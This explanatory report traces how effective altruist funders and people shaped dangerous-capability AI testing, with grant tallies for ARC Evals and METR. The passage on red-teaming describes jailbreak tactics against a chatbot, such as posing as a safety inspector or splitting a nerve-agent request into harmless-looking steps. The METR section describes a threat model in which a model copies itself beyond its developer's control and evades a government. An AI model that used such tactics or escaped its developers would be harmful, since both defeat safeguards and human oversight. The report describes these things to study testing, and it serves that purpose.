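# How much effective altruist funding and personnel shaped the AI evaluation field

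## What AI evaluation is, and what counts as effective altruist support

AI evaluation measures what an artificial intelligence model can do and how it behaves. Researchers have scored AI programs against one another for decades. In the early 2020s, nonprofits, companies, universities and government institutes also began testing the most advanced models for abilities that could help a person cause a catastrophe, or let a model cause one on its own. Some of the money and people behind this newer testing came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that began around 2010 and tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, or from donors in the same social circles. People disagree about how much came from these sources. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it is about which tests belong to the field and whose money belongs to the movement.

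### Benchmarks, red teams and evals

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. The classic example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that academics released in 2009. A program guesses the object in each photograph, and its score is the share of guesses that match the labels. Anyone with the photographs can repeat the test and get the same score.

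Red-teaming means probing a system as an adversary would to find its weaknesses, usually without a fixed list of questions. Suppose a company has trained its chatbot to refuse help with making a nerve agent. A chemist on the red team might spend a week trying to get the recipe anyway, for example by posing as a safety inspector or by splitting the request into ten steps that each look harmless. If a trick works, the company has found a weakness to fix, but it learns less if they all fail, because the next attacker may think of something else.

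A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something that would enable severe harm. Beth Barnes, co-founder of the testing nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), described how testers design these evaluations to Filan in the July 2024 podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. They begin with a threat model, a story of how something very bad might happen. In one such story, a model copies itself onto computers outside its developer's control and keeps running there. The testers then work out what the model would have to do. It would need to find machines powerful enough to run it and pay for them, perhaps by dealing with criminals, while a government tries to stop it. The testers cannot have a model deal with real criminals, so they build a substitute task that they can run repeatedly. Filan's example was setting up a new Bitcoin address on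 a new computer.

The most realistic version of a task like this might take weeks and cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars in computing. METR therefore also wanted shorter, cheaper tasks, with enough of them to average out luck, and ideally a simple question that tracks the hard part, such as whether a model can recognise the right next step. Each simplification makes the test less realistic, and Barnes described much of the work as keeping that loss small.

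People in AI safety shorten all this to "evals", a word that also covers alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Barnes did not think the word mattered much, but did distinguish evals from ordinary benchmarks. A benchmark is usually just a data set, often not designed to test for a specific danger. An eval in METR's sense is closer to a protocol in which testers fix spurious failures on a practice set of tasks, run the model on a separate test set, and watch for signs that the measurement has gone wrong. Barnes also distrusted exam questions as a stand-in for real work. A medical exam predicts fairly well how good a doctor a person will be, but is much worse at predicting what a model can do on a ward.

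The protocol matters because a low score is the reassuring result in a dangerous-capability evaluation, but it may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough, whereas a team in a benchmark contest wants a high score and will work to get it. Evaluators therefore stress elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools or fine-tuning (extra training on a narrow set of examples). Barnes's team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release and forecast how soon the public would get more out of the model than the testers had. The public's gains were at the low end of the forecast, which is mildly reassuring, though Barnes would still not rule out that some untried technique could make GPT-4 far more capable. A low score is hard to interpret even when a person takes the test. An Anthropic research engineer scored nothing on one of METR's tasks after spending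 the whole time on an ambitious approach that did not work.

These categories overlap. A set of hacking puzzles with a scoring rule has the form of a benchmark, but its purpose is to evaluate dangerous capabilities, and Barnes expected some evals to end up looking like benchmarks. So who gets credit for a test depends on whether a historian classifies it by form or by purpose.

The size of the "evaluation field" depends on how it is defined. In a wide sense, it includes all measurement of AI systems, from image recognition and translation to audits for racial bias and a hospital's checks on a diagnostic program. EA cannot have built that field, because ImageNet appeared before the movement had a name, and the universities and companies that measure AI had their own reasons for doing so. In a narrow sense, the field is testing for catastrophic risk, which began with only a handful of organisations,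 so one generous funder could matter a great deal. People who disagree about whether EA created AI evaluation may have different fields in mind.

Even the narrow field is hard to measure. Developers test their own models and pay for it from company budgets, which don't appear in public lists of grants. A funder could supply most of the grants to independent testers and still fund only a modest part of all testing.

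### Effective altruism and its funders

*Frequently asked questions and common objections*, on the movement's website, defines effective altruism as the project of finding the best ways to help others and putting them into practice. It distinguishes the philosophy from the community of people who try to act on it. This makes it harder to decide later who counts as an effective altruist, since a person can hold the philosophy and avoid the community, or the reverse.

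Much of the movement's early attention went to global poverty, where donors could compare charities by lives saved per dollar. Many members were drawn to other causes by the argument that, if the future could hold vastly more people than are alive now, preventing a disaster that ends it (an existential risk) might do more good than any aid programme. Some members came to see advanced AI as the most likely source of such a disaster. In Rethink Charity's 2019 survey of the movement, 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had left global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and existential risk, the category that includes AI. This means a little under a quarter of all respondents had moved to that category.

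80,000 Hours, a careers service that grew up inside the effective altruism movement, announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would focus its proactive effort on artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Its reasons were that companies might plausibly build such a system within a decade and that few people were working on the dangers. Other effective altruists still prioritize malaria or farm animals, so money from an effective altruist source doesn't necessarily go to AI safety.

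The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to GiveWell (2017), it began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017. It has described its relation to EA differently over time. In a 2015 post on the EA Forum, Open Philanthropy called itself "partly associated with this label" and said that many of its staff had strong social ties to the community. It also said it was unusually well placed to apply EA values to causes that were not "about" effective altruism, and explained why it was not then funding groups that promote the movement. It later funded the movement too, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's 2025 report on the name change listed the effective altruism community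 among the things it had paid for.

The two announcements of Open Philanthropy's renaming as Coefficient Giving do not mention effective altruism. In the first, the organisation took credit for having "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015 onwards (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In the second, *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025), it described its past self as mainly "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" and said that its principles had not changed. It still picks causes that are important, neglected and tractable, which is the standard EA test. Not mentioning the movement is weak evidence of distance from it when the founders, method and recipients all suggest a close connection. For counting money, Open Philanthropy belongs with EA, even if its current staff would prefer another label.

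Longview Philanthropy, which Natalie Cargill founded in 2018, advises wealthy donors and makes grants on AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. According to its *About* page, many of its senior staff have signed the Giving What We Can Pledge, a promise from the EA movement to give away at least 10% of one's income. Longview also set up a fund jointly with the group that runs the pledge. *Longview Philanthropy*, a profile on the EA forum, lists Open Philanthropy among the backers of its running costs, and Open Philanthropy recorded two grants to it totalling $595,426. Because its staff, partners and early funding all come from the movement, Longview is the easiest funder to classify as effective altruist after the FTX Future Fund.

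The FTX Future Fund clearly counts as effective altruist support. It launched in February 2022 with plans to give away at least $100 million within the year, and it listed both safe AI and effective altruism among its interests (FTX Future Fund, 2022). William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, was on its team of four. Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried. According to the fund, his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, came out of a plan to "earn to give", an effective altruist idea about getting rich in order to donate. The fund ended when FTX collapsed in November 2022.

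The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is harder to classify because it has no formal tie to EA but overlaps with it in people and recipients. SFF aims at humanity's long-term survival. In *Apply for Funding to do Speculative AI Safety Work*, it describes itself as a "virtual fund", meaning that it runs the process for collecting and judging applications, and donors then decide where to give. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, who made a fortune from Skype and has spoken at EA's main conference. SFF has also given a good deal of money to organisations that use the EA label.

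Tallinn also links SFF to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an advocacy and grant-making group that works mainly on AI. Fortune (2020) names Tallinn as a co-founder of FLI and traces his worry about AI to an early investment in the London company DeepMind. Future of Life Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that FLI is not an EA or longtermist organisation. Its funding partly supports that answer. According to Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, Elon Musk paid for its first grant programme in AI safety, and its largest donor by far is the cryptocurrency programmer Vitalik Buterin, who has no role in its decisions. Tallinn has also given money and sits on its five-member board. In 2025 FLI spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants. It shares EA's concern with catastrophe from AI, but that alone does not make it part of the movement.

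### Counting money and counting people

This gives two ways to count EA support. The narrow count includes only money from funders that grew out of the movement: Open Philanthropy, Longview, the FTX Future Fund, and EA Funds, a group of pooled funds that began at the Centre for Effective Altruism. The broad count adds existential-risk funders that overlap with EA, such as SFF, Tallinn personally and FLI. The two counts can differ widely. For example, if a testing nonprofit received $10 million in donations, with $2 million from Open Philanthropy, $4 million from SFF and the rest from a bank's charitable foundation, EA's share would be 20% on the narrow count and 60% on the broad one.

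The narrow count fits how SFF and FLI describe themselves, and it avoids classing everyone who fears extinction from AI as an effective altruist. The broad count would include Musk's early gift to FLI, which would be odd to call EA money. But the broad count is better for judging whether one small social circle decides which evaluators survive, because the same few people are involved with funders inside and outside the narrow count. It seems safest to give both figures wherever the records allow.

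Some smaller traps affect either count. Open Philanthropy pays part of Longview's costs, and Longview steers other donors' money, so adding up what each funder reports can count a dollar twice. Promised money also differs from money received. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an article of early 2026, recalls that some nonprofits had banked on FTX grants and that the collapse led to clawbacks. (Transformer, an AI news publication, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its own main funder, which gives some idea of how far this money reaches.)

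The same article points to a source of money that fits neither count well, because it could be both EA money and AI industry money. Staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, hold shares worth billions of dollars, and many plan to give away much of that wealth. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has written that these employees could become major donors to the sort of nonprofit that might review Anthropic's safety claims.

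People are harder to classify than funders. Going to a student group, working at an organization with EA funding and calling oneself an effective altruist are different things, and a staff history tends to record jobs but not beliefs. Anthropic's staff show how these signs can conflict. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. Three of them were recruiters, who may have gone to find staff. Ben Mann, a co-founder, published a post in 2019 on why "I now identify as an Effective Altruist", which is clear evidence, but only of his own view at the time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has signed the Giving What We Can Pledge but has also kept a distance from the movement, so he would be counted as an effective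 altruist if the test were pledges but not if it were what people now call themselves.

A movement can also shape a field in ways other than funding and hiring. It can supply methods, such as long practical tasks in place of exam questions, or a habit of heavy elicitation. It can influence which risks testers look for first, such as self-copying models rather than unfair hiring software. Each kind of influence can occur without the others. A government laboratory could run on taxes and employ career scientists, yet still test for self-copying because people close to EA first identified it as a danger to test for. Or an EA grant could pay a university security group to continue the hacking contests it has run for years, in which case the movement would have supplied little besides money.

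Grant databases can show who paid, and career histories can show who moved where, with the cautions above. Tracing a method means comparing it with what testers did before. The choice of risks is probably the hardest to trace, because several groups can come to fear the same thing independently. Biologists and intelligence agencies, for example, worried about engineered germs without being influenced by effective altruists.

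In the interview with Barnes, Filan wondered why people worried about extinction seemed keener than academics to build good tests, and suggested that being "ideologues" might help by giving them particular things to look into. Barnes thought that groups like METR did somewhat better than academic incentives allowed, partly because they could more easily get money to pay large numbers of people to attempt tasks. Much of the work is tedious, such as checking that a data set is not broken in some silly way, and researchers can get a reasonable share of the academic credit without doing it. Barnes was more doubtful that ideology helped, and said that people worried about extinction were "definitely not the only people who do good ML science".

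## Four accounts of where the field came from

People explain the rise of dangerous-capability testing in four main ways. Some credit or blame the part of the effective altruism movement that worries about AI. Some think it grew out of machine learning researchers' old habit of scoring their own programs. Others see it as security testing and safety engineering under a new name. Still others think AI companies and governments needed the tests and would have found someone to run them anyway. Most of the people who make these claims were writing about AI safety research as a whole, or about AI policy in Washington, so their claims need some adapting before anyone can check them against the history of testing.

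### The AI safety community built it

80,000 Hours tells this story with pride. Its *AI safety fieldbuilding* counts a few dozen people working full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand in 2025. It attributes some of the growth to public interest but much of it to "active fieldbuilding", which means recruiting people, training them and giving them somewhere to work. An hour spent on recruiting can lead to many hours of research. A student might take an online course, win a place on a mentoring programme and then get a job at a testing nonprofit, with one donor paying for all three.

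*The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by an employee of Coefficient Giving, lists grants of this sort, including some to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, and MATS, which trains researchers. The employee believes that such work had "large and predictable effects" on people now in AI safety, citing surveys by Coefficient Giving and many conversations. But the employee is judging their own employer's grants, and people who say a course helped them may not know what they would have done without it. Both pages also cover all of AI safety, of which testing is only one branch.

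A better argument for the community's importance is that universities were not doing the work. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, while most academics considered alignment "very fringe". If few professors would work on the subject, somebody outside the universities had to pay for it, and EA donors were willing.

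*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the ideas from the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, through a research agenda called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, to current work on aligning and controlling models. The paper calls the field's path "heavily influenced" by EA. As part of its case, it matches technical problems to older stories, such as "negative side effects" to Bostrom's machine that ruins the world by making paperclips. Such matches suggest where a worry came from, but they are weak evidence about who built the tests.

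Some members of the community tell the same story with regret. In forum discussions in 2026, they called evals the community's flagship project and a mistake. By their account, people worried about AI had to choose around 2023 between asking governments to slow AI down and asking companies for conditional promises to stop or add safeguards if a test showed that a model could do something dangerous. Somebody had to run the tests, so money and talent went to the outside testers METR and Apollo Research. One critic guessed that such plans had absorbed about 60% of the community's people and funding. Others in the same discussion replied that interest in evals predated the idea of conditional promises, and that most people in AI safety work on something else.

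The regret is good evidence that the community thought of evals as its own project, since people rarely take the blame for someone else's failure. It is weaker evidence of how large a role the community played, because the critics wanted the resources to go to campaigning instead, and one of them advised a campaign group.

Outsiders have made a similar claim as an accusation. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics in the article argued that this funding puts people where they can advise on new laws, and that those people draw attention to future catastrophes and away from what AI already does, such as spreading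 bias and misinformation. Lawmakers, the critics said, then favour remedies such as licences for advanced AI, which the largest companies can obtain most easily. Two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had financial and personal ties to Open Philanthropy or its main donor.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, expected this to produce "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, objected that so much of the influence was hidden.

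Open Philanthropy replied that it had no active role in screening or placing the fellows, that many of its grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe, and that licensing would burden big companies most. Horizon said it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. Politico had found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued ideological diversity.

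The accusation later appeared in a letter to the head of RAND, a think tank with Open Philanthropy grants, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published in September 2024. The letter cited Politico and alleged that RAND had "an outsized role" in drafting President Biden's order on AI. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) made a similar claim about White House advisers from a Georgetown University centre that Open Philanthropy funded. It also noted that donors often support people who already agree with them, in which case the money amplifies a view without creating it.

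All of this concerns policy staff, who do not test models. It matters for evaluation if they helped make testing a government priority, which would have created work for testers. The connection was more direct in Britain, where the government's AI taskforce named ARC Evals (later METR) as one of four new partner organisations in 2023. Three of the four had money from EA donors. The government disputed that EA had influenced its policy.

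*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, was interested in how such a community keeps itself going. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's money was arriving. Some computer science professors used FTX Future Fund grants to get out of teaching for a semester and thought of the money as just another grant.

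They studied four places where the group does this: web forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Their opening example is an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* (Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI), follows the forums and takes a job building language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers that other members have posted. The study found that recruitment and research reinforced each other, and that members who moved into companies, universities and policy groups took the community's ideas with them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography and highlights its account of the community's close-knit networks, jargon, and heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and of the danger that everyone ends up thinking alike.

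The study describes a plausible route from an EA student group to a job in AI testing. But it was designed to cover only one community, so it could not compare that community's influence with that of, say, academic computer science or the security industry.

If this account is right about testing, EA funders should have supplied most of the early grants to independent testers, on the narrow count or at least the broad one. The founders should have belonged to the EA community before they tested anything. EA members should have been writing about tests for self-copying or deception before universities, companies and governments ran them.

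### Machine learning has always tested itself

A machine-learning researcher might find the focus on donors odd, because someone was bound to test models on hacking once they could write working code, just as earlier researchers had tested them on translation.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) describes some of this history. In the 2000s, projects such as the Newell test and the Cognitive Decathlon listed the abilities that an intelligent program should have and proposed tasks for each. Large sets of language tasks, including SuperGLUE, BIG-Bench and HELM, came later. HELM tested more than 30 models with the same procedure and scored them on fairness and robustness as well as accuracy, so academic benchmarks already covered some safety concerns.

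Burden, a researcher at Cambridge, also gives a mathematical reason for treating evals and benchmarks as one practice. A benchmark score is usually the average of a model's results across tasks. If each success earns one point, a model that completes 3 of 12 tasks scores 25%, whether the tasks involve labelling photographs or copying files to a new server.

Burden classes both this and evals as performance-oriented evaluation, which measures how a model does on a particular set of tasks. The alternative is capability-oriented evaluation, which tries to measure the underlying ability that explains the results. For a program that solves mazes, the first kind of test gives the share of mazes solved. The second might give the largest maze the program can reliably solve, which helps predict how it will do on a maze it has never seen. Burden intends the comparison as a criticism, since it implies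 that evals share the weaknesses of benchmarks, but the criticism holds only if the two are alike.

Publication counts also fit this account. *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found 97.1% of them at machine-learning and language-processing venues. Automated metrics were part of the evidence in 93.8% of the papers. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was the largest topic, followed by red-teaming with 422 papers. Catastrophic risks hardly appeared. The paper criticises the field for measuring models while ignoring the people they affect (only 0.4% of the papers audited a system), but its figures also show a literature that follows ordinary computer science practice.

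Still, a paper's venue doesn't show who paid for it, as the professors with FTX grants illustrate. A count of peer-reviewed papers also misses reports that companies and testing nonprofits publish on their own websites, where much of the dangerous-capability work might be.

If benchmarking is the field's main source, evaluators should have taken their task formats, scoring and software from academic benchmarks, and machine-learning researchers on ordinary research money should have written many of the early tests. Tests of hacking or biology should also have appeared soon after models became good enough to score above zero, regardless of what donors were doing. This account would be weaker if earlier benchmark papers had no real counterpart to threat models and elicitation, which METR's staff regard as central to their work.

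### Security and safety engineers did it first

Burden's description of evals also supports a different origin for the field, in security testing. Burden writes that the word is in theory just a catchy shorthand for evaluation, but in practice refers to finding faults in existing models "through red-teaming or benchmarking". Burden's plainer name for the practice is "red-teamed risk assessment". On this view, evaluators work like security consultants who try to break into a bank's computers and then report how they got in.

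The overlap is easiest to see in hacking. Testers often list writing malware and exploiting software weaknesses among a model's possible dangerous capabilities. Burden objects that these are uses of a general ability to program, which could equally help a defender. Security professionals have long dealt with this double use, since a consultant hired to break into a bank needs a thief's skills. A hacking eval could therefore be an old test of security skills, now given to AI models.

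Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the US Department of Defense, has made a military version of this claim. He told VentureBeat in early 2024 that many defence officials had worked on AI "long before self-promoted 'effective altruists' stumbled into Washington policymaking circles". Beall, who had helped to set up the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said that the department had written a responsible AI policy and invested heavily in AI safety. He has first-hand knowledge but also an interest, since he has gone on to co-found Gladstone AI, which offers AI testing to government and industry. Investing in safety could also mean work such as checking that a targeting program works in fog, which is quite different from testing whether a chatbot could help to make a virus.

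Safety engineering is a broader tradition than security testing. An aircraft maker works out how a wing could fail, decides what load it must bear, and loads a test wing until it breaks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, report that treating AI safety as a branch of this discipline is an "increasingly popular idea". They think this trend is unfortunate and would prefer to define AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed papers, is more favorable to the comparison. It found work on many risks across the whole life of an AI system, and proposed placing AI safety within technological safety generally instead of tying it mainly to existential risk.

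These two papers are about how people should think of the field now, not where it came from. If the idea has only recently become popular, AI researchers may have noticed the likeness to engineering after they had developed their own methods. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the journal issue containing the study by Ahmed and colleagues, even suggested to Hendrix that people "return to more traditional engineering practices", which implies that AI developers have left those practices behind. Burrell meant building AI for one specific job, such as diagnosing a disease, where it is easier to understand and control.

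To show that AI evaluation descended from older security and safety testing, a historian would look for early evaluators who cited penetration tests, military exercises or hazard analysis, and for staff from those professions. The steps of an early eval should also match those of an older test closely enough that a practitioner from 2010 would recognise them. If the steps match but the staff and citations show no link, the evaluators probably reinvented something others already knew.

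### Companies and governments needed the tests

The demand account is assembled from several people's remarks, most of them made in support of other points. It begins with the companies that sell chatbots to the public, which need to know what those chatbots will do. Burden thinks companies took up red-teaming largely because of jailbreaks, the tricks users discovered for getting past a model's refusals. Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia all had red teams by 2023, and all had commercial reasons to avoid a scandal.

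Governments also needed tests. Burden notes that one aim of Britain's 2023 AI summit was to agree on measures for evaluating the most serious risks. Some policy researchers wanted a model's release to depend on passing safety evaluations, and a government that adopts such a rule has to find testers. In 2023, one existential-risk researcher at Cambridge doubted that groups like their own had become any better at persuading ministers. These groups had been trying for years, and the researcher thought that the world had changed instead.

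Even Politico's article on EA influence contains support for this account. Both supporters and critics of Open Philanthropy's network thought the network had grown largely because Washington had so few staff who understood technology. Horizon's director said that government offices would ideally have their own experts. EA donors filled the gap, but it was so large that someone else might well have filled it if they hadn't.

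Companies with different beliefs can also adopt the same precaution. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told VentureBeat that large language models pose no existential threat. Cohere still protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because losing them would be bad for business. Anthropic's head of security protects that company's weights out of fear of criminals, terrorists and hostile states. Similarly, one company might test its models for hacking ability to prevent a catastrophe, and another might do so to avoid a lawsuit.

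Suppliers outside EA were available. Beall's Gladstone AI says it has accepted no philanthropic money. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, backs a fund that supports independent evaluations. However, its *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* lists philanthropic partners alongside the AI developers, so the fund isn't a clear example of industry paying for its own evaluations.

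The main difficulty is that the demand may not have been independent of the movement. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former member of the AI safety community and now a critic of it, told Hendrix that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all came out of a bundle of ideologies that includes transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. Without those ideologies, Torres said, people almost certainly would not be talking about artificial general intelligence now. If that is right, some of the biggest buyers of tests owe their existence to the same circles as the testers. But Torres's bundle is much wider than EA, and DeepMind was founded at about the time EA began, so EA's share of the credit could be small even if Torres is right.

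A second difficulty is that buyers may want a different product. A company worried about scandal would pay to learn whether its chatbot insults customers, and might never ask whether the model can copy itself. A company that chooses its own examiner also has some reason to choose a lenient one. Burden mentions the cynical view that evals let companies "demonstrate" safety at a lower standard than a full evaluation would require.

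If the demand account is right, testing should have grown in step with product launches and government deadlines, and companies and taxpayers should soon have provided more money than grantmakers. Companies with few EA ties should also have developed similar tests at about the same time as Anthropic and OpenAI. Tests for self-copying or deception at those companies would be especially strong evidence for it, because ordinary commercial worries are less likely to lead to such tests.

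### Where the accounts agree and where they conflict

A single test can fit all four accounts. For example, Open Philanthropy might pay a machine-learning graduate to build a set of hacking tasks. The graduate would borrow puzzles from a security contest, score a model by the share it solves, and give the result to a company that needs it before a release. An EA donor would have supplied the money, security experts the puzzles, benchmark researchers the scoring method, and the company the demand. The accounts conflict only when someone claims that one contribution mattered far more than the others, or that the test would not have existed without it.

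Money is the clearest point of conflict between the people who credit the AI safety community and those who credit demand. Even there, both could be right about different years. Donors may have paid for the first testers and governments for most of what followed. The benchmark and engineering accounts are mainly about methods, and would survive the discovery that EA donors had paid for nearly everything. (Whether a funder's ties compromise a tester's judgement is a separate question, which arose in the September 2026 dispute over METR's independence.)

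One person's career can fit several of these accounts. Someone might have a doctorate in machine learning, two years on a company's red team, and a past in a university EA group. A historian who records only the EA background, or only the doctorate, is assuming which account is right.

The benchmark and engineering accounts agree that evals were not a new method but disagree about which older method they came from. Supporters of the effective altruist community can accept that the method was old and still credit the community with building the field. It could have done so by funding and staffing work that used existing methods to test whether models could copy themselves. Proof that evals are red-teaming under another name would therefore refute only the claim that the community invented them.

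The deepest disagreement is about what would have happened without EA. "EA built the field" might mean that nobody else would have built it, or only that others would have built it later. If governments would have set up similar testing two years later, EA's contribution was to start it two years sooner, which could matter a great deal when models improve so fast.

Critics such as Raji fear that the movement's money drew attention away from present harms. In their view, without it there might have been just as much testing, but of other things, such as bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. Ian Bremmer, president of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, wanted tests of how normal use of AI affects social behaviour and children's development, and told VentureBeat he had seen "very little of that from the EA movement to date". A proud insider and a hostile critic can therefore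 agree that EA shaped the field but disagree about whether it led to more testing overall.

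## Who paid for the first independent evaluators

If the AI safety community built dangerous-capability testing, EA funders should have paid for most of the early work by independent testers. METR and Apollo Research are good cases to check because critics of the community's spending on evals named both, and most of their large early grants are on record. Almost all the early grant money for the team that became METR came from existential-risk funders that overlap with EA, and very little came from funders that grew out of the movement itself. Apollo, by contrast, had large grants from Open Philanthropy almost from the start, so most of its early money counts as EA support whether or not the overlapping funders are included.

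### The Alignment Research Center in 2022

METR began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on how to align AI models with what people want. Open Philanthropy lists two grants to ARC, of $265,000 and $1.25 million. According to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*, which reproduces grant records, the smaller grant dates from March 2022 and the larger, a two-year grant, from November 2022. The same page says the smaller grant supported ARC's work on alignment strategies that companies could adopt right away and scale up for later models.

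Both grants were for general support, so ARC could spend them as it saw fit. METR says that none of the money paid for evaluation work. That fits the purpose of the first grant, and ARC had other research to fund. But general support is hard to trace, because a grant that covers one team's salaries frees other money for another team. METR may well be right about ARC's accounts, but ARC might still not have been able to afford an evaluation team without Open Philanthropy's grants.

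The FTX Foundation, the charity behind the FTX Future Fund, also gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC) $1.25 million in 2022. When FTX collapsed, ARC decided that the money morally belonged to the exchange's customers or creditors. It promised in *Funding from FTX* (2022) to set the sum aside until it could see how to return it responsibly. ARC thought this was an easy decision because it had not spent most of the grant and other supporters were willing to fill the gap. It thought the decision was harder for organisations that had already spent their FTX money on projects they would not otherwise have started. In 2024 ARC reported that it had returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative expenses.

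Open Philanthropy's second grant was also for $1.25 million and dates from the month FTX collapsed. It may have replaced the FTX grant, which would fit ARC's remark about other supporters, though two grants could also match by chance at such a round figure. ARC returned the FTX grant, so it counts for almost nothing in a tally of who paid for evaluation.

ARC Evals tested GPT-4 for dangerous autonomy before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. The first large grant earmarked for the team came at the end of April, so ARC's general budget probably paid for the test. If METR is right about Open Philanthropy's grants, that money came from other donors, whom ARC did not name in its post about FTX.

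### The first grants to ARC Evals

The April 2023 grant came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists a recommendation of $3,247,000 for the general support of ARC's evals team, the largest in that round. Austin (2023) shared the list on 30 April in *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs*. SFF marks any money it advanced to an applicant before a round ended, and it marked none for ARC Evals.

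Six people, whom SFF calls recommenders, judged the applications. Each estimated how much good the next dollar would do at each organisation. An algorithm then let the recommenders take turns allocating money according to those estimates. They discussed the results and revised their estimates. The donors decided how far to defer to each recommender and could adjust the final amounts. SFF says the process favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about, so a large grant doesn't mean that all six thought ARC Evals was the best use of the money.

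A second entry, for $1,401,000 to the same team, appeared on 6 July 2023 in the Future of Life Institute's *Alignment Research Center* (2023). FLI hoped the team would show how far away dangerous AI was and produce measures that companies could base commitments on. Adding this to SFF's figure gives $4,648,000, but that total is probably too high.

FLI and Jaan Tallinn were the two donors behind the SFF round, and SFF published one figure per recipient without splitting it between them, so FLI's $1,401,000 could be part of SFF's $3,247,000. The figures for the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit in the round, help to check this. SFF recommended $22,000 for it, and Future of Life Institute's *Center for AI Safety, Inc* (2023) records the same amount, with the same publication date as the ARC Evals entry. FLI is unlikely to have chosen exactly the same small sum for a separate grant. More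 likely, it paid the whole $22,000 and both organisations listed it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (2023) table for its next round, in the second half of 2023, supports this reading. It lists FLI's money and Tallinn's in separate columns, as parts of a joint effort. FLI therefore probably paid $1,401,000 of the April grant to ARC Evals, and Tallinn the other $1,846,000. The sums below use $3,247,000 as the total.

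On the narrow count, the only early money that was clearly EA support came from the Longtermism Fund, which Longview Philanthropy ran with Giving What We Can. In August 2023 the fund announced $220,000 for ARC Evals, mainly for staff. Giving What We Can said the team had already tested GPT-4 and Claude before their release and still needed millions of dollars for its plans over the next 18 months. The fund had raised a little over $750,000 from 598 donors in nearly a year, and this was the largest of the five grants it announced that month. Later lists of the fund's 2023 grants show the same $220,000 under ARC Evals's new name, METR, so someone adding up the grants could count it twice.

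Recorded grants to ARC Evals from SFF and Longview total $3,467,000. All of it is EA support on the broad count, but only Longview's $220,000, about 6%, qualifies on the narrow count. The total assumes that SFF's and FLI's figures overlap. If they don't, the narrow share would fall below 5%.

The result depends more on METR's account of Open Philanthropy's grants. If every dollar Open Philanthropy gave ARC had gone to the evaluation team, EA funders on the narrow count would have provided $1,735,000 of a total of $4,982,000, or about 35%. That assumption is extreme, since ARC had other work to pay for, and even then most of the money would have come from Tallinn and FLI.

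The broad figure counts FLI as part of the overlap, which FLI would dispute. Without FLI's share, Tallinn and Longview still supplied about 60% of the recorded money. A small circle of people worried about extinction, with Tallinn at its centre, paid for the team's early growth, but the largest EA funder was hardly involved.

### METR's money after 2023

ARC announced in September 2023 that the ARC Evals team would leave, and in December the team became an independent nonprofit called METR. Ten months later, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project with the think tank RAND. About $17 million of that was for METR, almost five times the recorded grants to ARC Evals.

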